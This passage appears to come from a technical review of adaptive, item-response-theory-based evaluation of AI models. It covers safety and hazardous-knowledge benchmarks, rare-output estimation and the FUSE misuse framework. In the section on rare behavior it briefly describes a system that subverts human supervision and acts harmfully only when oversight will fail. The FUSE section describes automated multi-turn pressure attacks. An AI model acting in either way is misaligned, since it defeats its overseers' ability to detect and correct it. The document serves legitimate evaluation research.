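An evaluator who knows the losses can therefore rank items by expected loss. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) describes a general method of this kind, called GoBOED. For each possible result of an experiment, it updates the beliefs and finds the action with the lowest loss that still meets the safety requirements with a set probability, such as 90%. It then chooses the experiment for which these losses are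 lowest on average.

In one simulation, the experimenter can count infections on only one day before setting quarantine rates for an epidemic. Expected information gain is highest on day 5, but the resulting policy is close to its best when the count takes place between about day 7 and day 11. In another, the experimenter takes one blood sample before choosing a drug dose. Expected information gain is highest at hour 17. Sampling at hour 22 or 23 generally leads to a lower dose, but Go and colleagues still consider hour 17 near-optimal, so ignoring the dosing decision when choosing the sampling time does little harm in this case.

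GoBOED provably ignores irrelevant knowledge under certain conditions. If the safety requirements depend on only some linear combinations of the unknown quantities, learning about the rest contributes nothing to the gradient that the method follows. In the three-level example, the difference between low and middle is similarly irrelevant.

GoBOED handles a single experiment and requires a convex loss function, roughly one with a single valley. A choice between safeguards and no safeguards doesn't need this method, since the evaluator can compare the two expected losses directly. It is harder to get the developer to say how many needless restrictions would be as bad as one missed danger. If nobody will give a number, information gain about whether the threshold is crossed is a sensible default.

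### Finding the best of several models

Another possible target is the identity of the best model in a group. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, present a method for this called SELECT-LLM. All the candidate models answer all the queries first. The method then decides which queries deserve a reference answer from an expert, and picks the query q with the smallest value of

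Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ Pₖ s(fⱼ(q), fₖ(q))

Pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best, fⱼ(q) is its answer, and s measures how similar two answers are. The rule favours queries on which the leading candidates disagree. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. If only the third model gives a different answer, the sum is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If only the second does, the sum is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The method picks the query with the lower sum, which here separates the two most probable models.

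After the expert supplies the reference answer, the method multiplies each model's probability by exp(s/τ), where s is now the similarity between the model's answer and the reference, and τ controls how much one answer changes the probabilities. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The selection rule approximates expected information gain because an exact calculation would have to sum over every reference answer an expert might write, which is impossible for open-ended text.

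Durmazkeser and colleagues tested SELECT-LLM on 23 datasets with 156 models, using stored answers. It found the best model with fewer annotations than the strongest competing method on every dataset, saving between 14.9% and 81.8%. When any model within a small margin of the best was good enough, it needed fewer annotations in 68 of 69 settings and 0.45% more in the other. On six datasets, a competing method did better at first, for up to 16% of the annotation budget.

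These savings apply only to annotation. If one run of an agent task costs $85 and a program can grade it, having every candidate attempt every task first would spend the money the evaluator wants to save.

Identifying the best model also doesn't establish whether any model is dangerous, since all the candidates could be below the threshold or all could be above it. If every candidate produced the same working attack on a difficult task, that would be strong evidence that all of them are dangerous, but SELECT-LLM would give the task the lowest priority because the responses don't separate the candidates. A ranking helps with the safeguards decision mainly when it shows that a new model does no better than one already considered safe.

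### Why the raw pass rate is biased

Selecting questions on which models disagree can preserve their ranking while distorting their scores. Suppose two models answer the same 80 of 100 questions correctly and disagree on the other 20, where the first is right 15 times and the second 5 times. They score 95% and 85% on the full set, but 75% and 25% on the questions where they disagree. The first model is still ahead, but neither model's score on those 20 questions is a good estimate of its score on the full set.

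Adaptive tests of a single model have a similar problem. If items are about equally discriminating, the most informative ones are usually those the model has roughly an even chance of passing. Suppose a bank has 60 items that a model passes 90% of the time, 20 that it passes half the time and 20 that it passes 10% of the time. Its pass rate on the whole bank would be 66%, but an adaptive test that concentrates on the middle 20 would give a raw pass rate of about 50%. A stronger model might pass 80 of the items 90% of the time and the hardest 20 half the time, for a bank-wide rate of 82%. It would also score about 50% on the adaptive test, which would concentrate on the hardest 20.

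Repeating those items would make the 50% figure more precise but just as misleading. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that adaptively chosen items may no longer represent the full benchmark, in which case reliable scores need a suitable correction. It adds that models are harder to compare directly because they receive different sequences of items.

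An ability estimate avoids this bias if the response model is right. Because the choice of each item depends only on earlier outcomes, the selection probabilities cancel when we compare how well two hypotheses explain the results, as Balsubramani points out. Unlike a plain average, the response model also accounts for each item's difficulty. The adaptive procedure in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) can report either kind of score, so anyone comparing its results needs to know which one it reported.

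The evaluator can estimate the bank-wide score by using the response model to predict the pass rate on every item the tested model did not attempt, then averaging those predictions with the observed results. If the response model is wrong, this average will be wrong. The evaluator can instead select items at random with known, unequal probabilities and reweight the outcomes, as active testing does.

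### Behavior too rare for random prompts

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know how often a model does something very rare. AISI's research agenda *Probabilistic Methods* gives the example of a system that tries to subvert human supervision and acts harmfully only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. If this happened once in 100,000 requests, it would happen ten times a day in a service that handles a million requests daily, but an evaluator would probably never see it in a test with a thousand prompts.

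Suppose the evaluator gives even odds that a model misbehaves on 1 in 100,000 prompts or never does. A random prompt then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of exposing the behavior, which would settle the matter and provide one bit. A clean answer provides almost nothing. The expected gain is

H(0.000005) − ½ H(0.00001) ≈ 0.000005 bits

The evaluator would need about 294,000 clean answers in a row to bring the probability that the model misbehaves to below 5%, which would cost about $26,500 at nine cents per answer. Ranking random prompts by expected information gain doesn't help unless the evaluator has some idea which prompts are more likely to trigger the behavior.

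Low-probability estimation tries to measure such rates with far fewer samples. One approach, importance sampling, draws prompts from a distribution in which the behavior is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of requests of a certain type and never on others, and that type makes up 1 in 10,000 real requests. An evaluator who tests 100 requests of that type should see about ten failures. Dividing the 10% failure rate by 10,000 gives the overall rate of 1 in 100,000. But the evaluator must find the right type of request first, and the estimate will be too low if the model also misbehaves elsewhere.

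In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this approach on small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely output. The true probabilities, which they established with about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 model calls.

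Another method doesn't have to find a triggering input. It splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines each first part with every second part, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial samples that would produce the target token. This works well only if the two parts are close to independent. Importance sampling did better overall, and both methods beat random sampling. But searching for inputs can't always work. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, finding an input with a given output would be infeasible, yet the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

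In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not know. Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event through a series of more common steps. For example, five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give an overall probability of 1 in 100,000. Their method generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the artificial-sample method did better because it tends to overestimate, and a safety evaluator might well prefer overestimates to underestimates.

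Some researchers hope to avoid sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple neural networks with random weights, but trained language models are much harder to analyse.

The experiments on small models cover only single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies complete answers to a fixed request. Its method alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by how much more or less probable it is under the original. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals.

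The same work shows that testing each request only once can miss harmful answers that appear over repeated attempts. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. These rates mostly reflect propensity rather than capability.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment. They estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the behavior, then fit a trend to the ten highest values. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution,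 so it may underestimate the risk from attackers who adapt their prompts to the model.

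## Response models and the adaptive testing loop

The examples so far have assumed pass rates, such as 10% without a skill and 80% with it. In practice, evaluators have to estimate these rates, usually from a calibration panel, a group of earlier models that have answered the items. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, is used to fit a curve to the panel's answers for each item, giving the chance of a pass at every level of ability. An adaptive test uses these curves as its likelihood, first to predict how informative an item will be and then to interpret the answer.

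### The one- and two-parameter models

The simplest response model is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model passes an item 50% of the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher.

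The two-parameter model, which appeared earlier with Fisher information, replaces θ − b with a(θ − b), where a is the item's discrimination.

When the discrimination parameter a = 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 12% of the time. When a = 0.5, these rates are 62% and 38%, so the item distinguishes the two models much less well.

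The Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption on eight refusal and truthfulness benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 models, and rejected it on all eight. Within each benchmark, discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten. An item's peak Fisher information grows with the square of its discrimination, so the most discriminating items had about a hundred times the peak information of the least discriminating.

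The Rasch model is still useful when the panel is small because it has fewer parameters to estimate. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses it because its item difficulties should stay the same, apart from a constant shift, when the panel changes.

### Calibrating the items

The panel's answers form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Calibration looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make this table most probable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning*, a textbook chapter, explains how this works for the Rasch model. The computer starts with a guess, predicts the pass probabilities and corrects the guess in proportion to the errors. In the two-parameter model, the correction to a model's ability has the sign of

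Σ a(y − P)

where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the sum runs over the items. If every a is 1 and a model passes 35 items when the current guess predicts 31, its ability goes up. An item's difficulty goes up if the panel passes it less often than predicted. Its discrimination goes up if models above its difficulty do better than predicted and models below it do worse.

The answers can't determine where the scale's zero is, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Evaluators usually set zero at the panel's average ability. An ability of 1.5 is therefore well above the panel's average, but doesn't by itself indicate danger. To place a danger threshold on the scale, someone has to decide which items a model at the threshold would pass.

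Estimating model abilities and item difficulties together can bias the difficulty estimates if each model has answered only a few items. Marginal estimation avoids this by averaging over a distribution of abilities instead of estimating each model's ability separately. The choice of method often matters little. Wang and colleagues found that the two methods ranked item difficulties almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.991.

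Discriminations need more care. If an item splits the panel perfectly, with every stronger model passing and every weaker one failing, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. A prior that makes extreme values unlikely prevents this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items using half of their panel and refitted them on the other half. The items kept 68% of their original discrimination with priors and 28% without.

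Calibration is cheap for multiple-choice questions. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, collecting nearly 370,000 answers from 29 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks cost about $100. Running the cyber range "The Last Ones" once on each of 12 models would cost about $1,000, at $85 a run, and would calibrate only one item. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) estimate that calibrating their text-generation benchmarks recovers its cost after about 70 later model evaluations. A developer that tests a few models a year would take a long time to recover that cost, unless it already had the panel's answers from earlier tests.

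### What guessing costs

A model that knows nothing still passes a four-option question one time in four. The three-parameter model allows for this with a guessing floor c:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose models pass an item 10% of the time without the skill and 80% of the time with it, and an evaluator rewrites the item as a four-option question. Models that would have failed now guess correctly a quarter of the time, so the pass rates rise to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325 and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. If a model is equally likely to have or lack the skill, the outcome has an entropy of 0.978 bits, of which 0.760 bits would remain if the evaluator knew whether the model had the skill. The expected information gain therefore falls by 45%, from 0.397 to 0.218 bits.

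A fail still lowers the probability of the skill to 18%, but it now happens 41% of the time instead of 55%. A pass raises the probability only to 72% instead of 89%, because it may have been a lucky guess.

Multi-select questions, like those in the Virology Capabilities Test, lose less information to guessing. If the correct answer can be any combination of one or more of four options, a blind guess succeeds one time in 15, and the gain is 0.335 bits.

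Whether the floor improves the response model depends on the benchmark. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calibrated five general benchmarks on more than 3,000 models. On TruthfulQA, a floor made the estimates more accurate. On the other four, the two-parameter model sometimes estimated ability slightly better but often needed much longer tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a floor improved the fit on at most one of their eight safety benchmarks, probably because most of them measure refusals, where there are no answer options to guess from.

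### Three rounds of an adaptive test

After calibration, the evaluator can repeatedly choose an item, observe the outcome and update beliefs about the model's ability. Suppose the ability is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The bank holds five items with no guessing floor. In each round, the evaluator picks the item with the largest expected information gain.

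| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Gain, round 1 (bits) | Gain, round 2 (bits) | Gain, round 3 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | −1 | 2 | 0.302 | 0.096 | 0.099 |
| K | 0 | 2 | 0.363 | used | used |
| L | 1 | 2 | 0.302 | 0.297 | used |
| M | 1 | 1 | 0.139 | 0.108 | 0.067 |
| N | 2 | 2 | 0.145 | 0.168 | 0.076 |

In round 1 the evaluator gives the model item K, and the model passes. Models at the five levels pass K with probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Multiplying the prior by these numbers and rescaling gives posterior probabilities of 0.004, 0.048, 0.400, 0.352 and 0.196. The average ability rises from 0 to 0.69, and the entropy falls from 2.12 to 1.76 bits.

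The model now looks stronger, so the harder item L is the best choice for round 2. Item M is just as difficult but has half the discrimination and about a third of the expected information gain. The model fails L, and the probabilities become 0.006, 0.078, 0.585, 0.292 and 0.039. The average ability drops to 0.28 and the entropy to 1.48 bits.

In round 3 the easy item J has the largest gain, and the model passes it. The evaluator had given a pass an 88% chance, so the result changes the estimates little. The average ability rises to 0.37, the entropy falls to 1.39 bits, and the chance that the ability is −1 or lower drops from 8% to 4%.

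If the evaluator only wanted to know whether the ability had reached 2, item N would be the better choice in round 3, with a gain of 0.044 bits against 0.007 for J.

Most published systems treat ability as continuous and choose items by Fisher information at the current estimate. The procedure in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* starts at an ability of 0 with a standard normal prior. After each answer, it finds the most probable ability by repeatedly adding the correction

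[−θ + Σ a(y − P)] / [1 + Σ a²P(1 − P)]

where the sums run over the items answered so far. The −θ term comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards 0. After a pass on item K, the first correction is (0 + 2 × 0.5) / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.5, and the next one brings the estimate to 0.52, where it settles.

Li and colleagues draw each item at random from the five most informative ones, so that the test doesn't depend too heavily on one type of question.

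### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of items. Li and colleagues instead stop when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen limit, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 led to tests averaging 70, 37 and 32 items. On HellaSwag, the 0.1 limit required 41 items, while tests with the two looser limits stopped at the minimum of 30.

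The standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the total Fisher information, so an error of 0.1 requires a total of 100. Without a guessing floor, an item with a discrimination of 1 provides at most 0.25, so the test would need at least 400 such items. If the items had a discrimination of 2, it would need at least 100. A test of 41 items can reach this error only if the bank contains items with much higher discrimination.

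An evaluator who is comparing models can stop sooner. Balkır and colleagues stop when they are 95% confident about the order of each pair of neighbouring models in the ranking, or when the budget runs out. If a pair is still uncertain, they give the next item to the model whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most per dollar. In their experiments, tests with this stopping rule used 32% fewer items than fixed-length tests. Mastery tests save items in a similar way when the evaluator only needs to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

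### Repeated trials and graded scores

Language models often give different answers to the same question. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing*, asked ChatGPT the same multiple-choice question five times and got four different options. A single answer can't show whether a surprising result comes from chance or from a flaw in the response model. If the predicted pass rate is 90%, one fail is unremarkable. But 20 or more fails in 40 runs would happen by chance about twice in ten billion sets of runs, so the prediction must be wrong for that language model and item.

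Wang and colleagues therefore ran each model in their panel 40 times on each item and fitted the response model to the number of passes. If the true pass rate is 50%, 40 runs measure it with a standard error of about 0.08. On items generated to be borderline for a particular model, the typical gap between predicted and observed pass rates was between 0.14 and 0.34, depending on the model and category. Much of the gap was therefore not sampling noise. Repeating an item measures how often the model passes that item, which may differ from what its ability predicts, so running 40 different items once each is usually a better way to measure ability. Repeating a long agent task may be the only option, since few similar tasks exist, but 40 runs of "The Last Ones" would cost $3,400.

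When an evaluator can obtain a probability of success for each answer, that probability can replace many pass/fail runs. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that began with a panel of 100 members with pass/fail answers. Adding 50 members with recorded probabilities made the item estimates slightly more precise than adding another 100 with pass/fail answers. This result assumes that the recorded probabilities contain little noise.

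Graded scores also provide more information per run. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the graded response model, which gives each score k its own difficulty:

P(score at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

With only two possible scores, this response model is the two-parameter model. Suppose the item that AI models pass with probability 0.1 without the skill and 0.8 with it also awards partial credit, and that they earn at least partial credit with probability 0.4 without the skill and 0.96 with it. The expected information gain then rises from 0.397 to 0.451 bits. A similar response model could handle the 0-to-4 ratings that Anthropic's biologists gave in red-teaming, but it would also have to allow for differences between graders.

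Balkır and colleagues extend the approach to continuous scores between 0 and 1. They keep the logistic curve for the average score μ and assume normally distributed noise with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scores are. The noise is largest when μ is 0.5 and shrinks to zero as μ approaches 0 or 1. The rest of the adaptive loop stays the same.

### Several abilities at once

A dangerous task may require several skills, such as biological knowledge and planning. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes models that give each tested model a list of abilities and each item a matching list of loadings, which are the weights on those abilities. With two abilities, the usual form is

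P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − d)))

where k₁ and k₂ are the loadings and d sets the difficulty. A textbook question might load only on knowledge, while an agent task might load on both. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong planner can make up for missing knowledge. That is a doubtful assumption for an attack in which every step has to work.

A response model with a single ability is often too simple. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' safety results, while three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and handling of harm in context) explained 77%. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) compares two adaptive tests of a commercial agent. After 100 questions, a test with several abilities and D-optimal selection estimated the full score with an average error of 1.97 percentage points. A test based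 on the Rasch model, which has a single ability, had an average error of 2.92 points, almost the same as random selection at 2.94.

New items are a problem for all of these models because no panel has answered them yet. Some researchers predict an item's parameters from its text. *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration?* (2026) warns that such predictions can identify the main ability an item measures without separating the abilities well enough for valid standard errors.

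### FUSE, a framework for chemical and biological risk

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a response model directly to dangerous capabilities. It tests 12 commercial models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families on three steps towards misuse: knowing hazardous science, giving in to pressure, and producing usable instructions.

| Pipeline | Material | Measure | Range across the 12 models |
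|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3,773 four-option questions | Ability, estimated separately for biology and chemistry | −2.05 to 1.59 in biology, −4.09 to 1.21 in chemistry |
| Defence | 298 scenarios with five turns each | Resistance to pressure, 0 to 100 | 60.2 to 99.6 |
| Harm | 200 open-ended requests | Severity of the answers given, 0 to 100 | 69.3 to 78.0 |

The knowledge pipeline uses a guessing floor of 0.25 and gives every item a discrimination of 1, because 12 models are far too few to estimate 3,773 separate discriminations. It calculates each item's difficulty from p, the share of the panel that answered correctly:

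b = log((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

If nine of the 12 models answer an item correctly, its estimated difficulty is −0.69. One more correct answer lowers it to −1.25, so the estimate for any single item is rough. These errors largely average out over thousands of items, and leaving each model out of the calibration in turn hardly changed the ranking. Abilities and raw scores rank the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.986 in biology and 1.000 in chemistry. The response model is useful here mainly because it gives a standard error for each ability.

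An empty reply counts as a wrong answer, so a filter that blocks hazardous questions makes a model look less knowledgeable. Claude's estimated ability in biology fell from 0.77 with Opus 4.5 to −0.37 with Opus 4.8. Blocked questions or a real loss of knowledge could explain this drop.

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost equal in knowledge, but Claude scored nearly 30 points higher on defence. Part of this difference comes from filtering outside the model, since 68% of Claude Opus 4's turns came back empty and counted as refusals. In scenarios where every turn received a reply, its defence score was 69.4, compared with 89.9 overall. When models with strong defences complied, their answers were about as severe as those of other models. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge generally rose within each model family, and severity did not fall.

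A language model graded the defence and harm results. Three human experts ranked the results in a broadly similar order, but the language model's scores were 23.8 points higher than theirs on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to compare models and not to measure absolute risk.

FUSE does not select questions adaptively; every model answers all 3,773. Its standard errors can still be used to estimate how many questions adaptive selection could save. DeepSeek-V3's ability in biology has a standard error of 0.105 after 1,938 questions, or a total Fisher information of about 91. Under FUSE's response model, each question provides at most 0.155, so even perfect selection would need about 590 questions for the same precision, a saving of at most 70%. Questions with higher discriminations could save more, but they can't be identified with FUSE's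 response model.

Choosing questions by how much information they give about this ability would also ignore the difference between textbook science and hazardous knowledge, because the response model treats questions of equal difficulty as interchangeable. Only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern specific hazards. Ranking the models by accuracy on those 304 gives nearly the same order as the full bank, with a correlation of 0.93, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaces GPT-5.5 at the top by a margin within the standard error.

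In the chemical and biological defence test, an automated attacker adapts to the tested model by choosing each new prompt according to whether the model refused, partly complied or fully complied with the last one. The attacker chooses prompts to keep pressing the model to comply, and does not calculate which prompt would reveal the most about the model.

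## How few items adaptive selection needs on safety benchmarks

Response models that estimate a separate discrimination for each item can allow larger savings than the 70% possible with FUSE's model. Five research teams, two working on safety benchmarks and three on general capabilities, have measured such savings by replaying stored answers. They take AI models that have already answered a whole benchmark, use only the answers a shorter test would have collected, and compare the outcome with the full result.

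All five studies choose items by Fisher information at the current ability estimate, or by D-optimality, its version for several abilities. Expected information gain can rank items differently early in a test, and the largest reductions in test length come from tests of only six to ten items. It might do better on tests that short, but none of the studies tried it.

### Refusal and general safety benchmarks

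*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, by Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, covers six benchmarks. For each one, the team repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated a two-parameter response model on the rest, and gave the ten models adaptive tests of various lengths. They calculated the rank correlation between the ten models' ability estimates and their scores on the full benchmark. A rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. On five of the six benchmarks, the correlation reached 0.90 with at least 80% fewer items than the full benchmark.

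The table shows the results for every benchmark except WMDP-Bio, which tests hazardous knowledge. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and the other four consist of harmful or adversarial requests.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in adaptive test | Saving | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
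| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.90 not reached | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Much of the saving comes simply from using fewer items, even if they are chosen at random. On AIR-Bench, 38 random items reach a correlation of 0.93, so random selection also saves more than 99%. Adaptive selection cuts the test further, from a few dozen items to six. This further cut hardly matters when an answer costs a few cents, but it would matter a lot if an expert had to grade each one.

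On HarmBench, adaptive selection had no advantage over random selection. On SafetyBench, it did better at first but then stopped improving. With 19 items, the methods based on the response model had a correlation of about 0.71, against 0.46 for random selection. But the adaptive test was still at 0.70 with 68 items, while random selection passed 0.90 at about 556. The choice of items was probably too narrow. The ability estimates don't seem to be at fault, since they eventually reached 0.97 with random items. One method of building a fixed subset also stopped improving at 0.82, but it reached 0.91 when Spagliardi and colleagues made it draw equally from four bands of difficulty.

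The paper suggests checking in advance how much the items' discriminations vary relative to their average. If they vary a lot, a few items carry most of the information and adaptive selection should help. This is only a rough guide. SimpleSafetyTests has the most uniform discriminations of the six benchmarks, yet adaptive selection clearly helped there. Random selection eventually did better on SafetyBench, which has some of the least uniform.

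Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a larger panel, with up to 192 models and eight benchmarks, and mainly tried to recover the full score rather than the ranking. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested the rest. About ten adaptive items were enough for three benchmarks: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another test of refusing harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (which checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless ones). The estimated scores had 18–34% less error than with ten random items, and the rankings correlated with the full-benchmark rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. The three benchmarks have 296, 438 and 1,318 usable items, so a ten-item test uses 97–99% fewer items.

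The advantage of adaptive selection shrank quickly as the tests got longer. At 25 items, its error was 4–21% lower than that of random selection, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues saw the same convergence on AIR-Bench and offer an explanation. A bank has a limited number of highly discriminating items. An adaptive test uses them up early and continues with weaker ones, while a growing random sample picks up more of them by chance. A random sample also stays representative of the benchmark even if the response model is wrong.

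On HarmBench, Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from adaptive selection even with nine items, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear benefit with ten. One team scored rankings and the other scored errors, and they used different versions of the benchmark. The larger panel may also have produced better estimates of discrimination, but neither study isolates the cause of the difference.

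Adaptive selection kept its lead over random selection for longer on a composite score for all eight benchmarks, where 25 adaptive items were about as accurate as 55 random ones. For the composite to make sense, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first had to reverse the OR-Bench-Hard score, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. With 25 random items, reversing it raised the rank correlation with the full composite from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any selection method they tried produced. An evaluator with limited time should therefore decide what the score means before working on how to choose the items.

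### Hazardous biology questions

WMDP-Bio is the closest of these benchmarks to a dangerous-capability test. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon. Spagliardi and colleagues ran it on 29 models, set ten aside, and used the other 19 for calibration. A correct answer counts as unsafe, so a high "safety ability" on this benchmark means the model has little hazardous knowledge.

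The adaptive test needed 78 questions to reach a correlation of 0.90, a 94% reduction. The same number of random questions reached 0.86 and the best fixed subset of that size reached 0.87, so choosing a fixed set carefully barely helped. Adaptive selection was still slightly ahead at 234 questions, with 0.92 against 0.91.

The advantage is modest, and the evidence for it is thin. The response model has more than 2,500 parameters, two per question, estimated from the answers of only 19 AI models. It also doesn't account for guessing, although the questions are multiple-choice.

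The savings in money are also small. At nine cents per answer, testing a model costs about $115 with all 1,273 questions, $21 with 234 random ones and $7 with 78 adaptive ones. The same proportional savings would be valuable for long cyber tasks or answers that need expert grading, but none of the five studies covers those formats.

### Capability benchmarks and a production agent

Spagliardi and colleagues took their adaptive method from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), by Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, who developed it to track models during training. Hofmann's team tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six language models on six capability benchmarks, using response models calibrated on 102 other models. They measured validity by how well a short test on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same capability.

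With ten random items and a raw score, the predicted rank was off by an average of 20.0 places. Scoring the random items with the response model reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the three figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so the choice of items hardly affected the accuracy of the predicted rank. But adaptive selection still reduced noise at 500 items, where scores varied less than half as much from one saved version to the next as they did with random items. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the adaptive test was more valid and less noisy with a fiftieth of the items.

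Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions. A random 100-item test from MMLU contained 0.75 of them on average, and an adaptive one contained 0.01. Strong models are often marked wrong on these questions, so the questions have low estimated discrimination and the selection rule rarely picks them.

Li and colleagues, whose panels had thousands of models, needed an average of 30 to 89 items per benchmark. On three of their five benchmarks, the adaptive test estimated ability more accurately than 100 random items or any of the published fixed subsets they tried. On ARC, a set of science questions, 89 adaptive items gave an average error of 0.084 on the ability scale, compared with 0.183 for 100 random items.

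The results were less favourable for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, when the goal was to estimate the percentage of correct answers. Seventy adaptive items had an average error of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 100 random items. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, so 70 random items should still have a smaller error than 70 adaptive ones, at about 3.1 points.

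*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* follows a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users as its developers change it. A full run of the agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The study uses 287 runs from the first four weeks for calibration and 287 from the next three and a half weeks for testing. The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points. The fixed subset has one question from each of many narrow bands of difficulty.

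| Questions | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The adaptive test that models a single ability, using the Rasch model, did worse than random selection at every length up to 75 questions. The adaptive test that models several abilities beat random selection and one fixed subset at every length, though another fixed subset, built by grouping questions with similar past results, was very slightly ahead at 50 questions. Adaptive selection can therefore be worse than random selection if the response model is too simple.

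### What agreement with the full benchmark proves

A short test that agrees with the full benchmark gives the same score with fewer items, but it also inherits the benchmark's flaws, so the score may not track danger. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make this point about their own tests, and add that the chosen items may not stay informative for future models. Testing whether the score tracks danger would require comparing it with stronger evidence, such as the results of an uplift trial. Hofmann and colleagues come closest to checking a score against outside evidence, but they compare one benchmark with another.

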